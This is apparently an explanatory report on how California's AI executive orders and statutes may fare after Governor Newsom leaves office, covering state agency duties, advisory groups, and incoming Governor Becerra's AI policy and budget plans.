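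Newsom's term ends in January 2027. A later governor can reverse an executive order, as UCLA law lecturer Alex Alben points out in the Daily Bruin's *California's AI regulations could shift with November governor's race, experts say* (2026). Orders don't seem to lapse automatically. The California Department of Technology still lists technology orders from 2009 and 2010, when Arnold Schwarzenegger was governor, though being listed doesn't prove an order is still in force.

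N-5-26 may lose its influence under a new governor even if it is never revoked. Most of its tasks had a single deadline, which has passed. Outsiders can't enforce the order in court, so a governor who lost interest could stop asking about it. The recommendations on certifications and contractor responsibility are the most vulnerable, because they take effect only if a governor acts on them. If Newsom leaves office without doing so, his successor will decide whether to adopt them.

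The CISO's duty to review new federal designations has no end date, so it would continue under the next governor unless that governor withdrew it.

Laws are more durable than executive orders. The Legislature would have to vote to end the disclaimer that SB 896 requires, or to end the high-risk inventory before 2029. *Government Code section 11549.65*, as published by Public.Law, also requires CDT to update the state's GenAI report when the technology changes significantly, and the Office of Emergency Services to analyze GenAI threats to critical infrastructure "as appropriate." If the next governor revoked N-9-26, GovOps would still have to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405, but by the later dates in those laws.

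The advisory groups depend more on the people around Newsom. His wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, leads the Innovation Council's working group on children's online safety, which will need a new leader in January. The State Technology Council should carry on more easily, since most of its seats belong to whoever runs technology for an agency. It also has work to do, because Envision 2026 expires on December 31 and CDT planned a one-year roadmap for 2027 to cover the period until the next long-term plan.

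### Becerra's plans

Voters elected Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former U.S. health secretary, as governor on November 3, 2026. According to *It’s official* (Kuang, 2026), he is unlikely to depart much from Newsom's policies and has avoided sweeping promises.

Becerra has been fairly specific about his plans for AI developers. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that he called GovOps's November report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would work with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He does not appear to have announced plans for AskCA, Poppy or the vendor certifications.

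On December 1, Newsom said he would sign another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI safety bills that four lawmakers have drafted. Starting early could save months if the bills pass. But the Legislature may change them considerably, and some of the GovOps employees preparing for them may also be trying to meet the May deadline for verifiers.

The state constitution requires Becerra to propose a budget by January 10, soon after he takes office. CBS News' *Becerra prepares to take office as California governor, with budget challenges looming* describes a difficult budget. CDT has encouraged departments to ask for Poppy in their budget requests for the next fiscal year, so his proposal may show how many of them think it is worth paying for.
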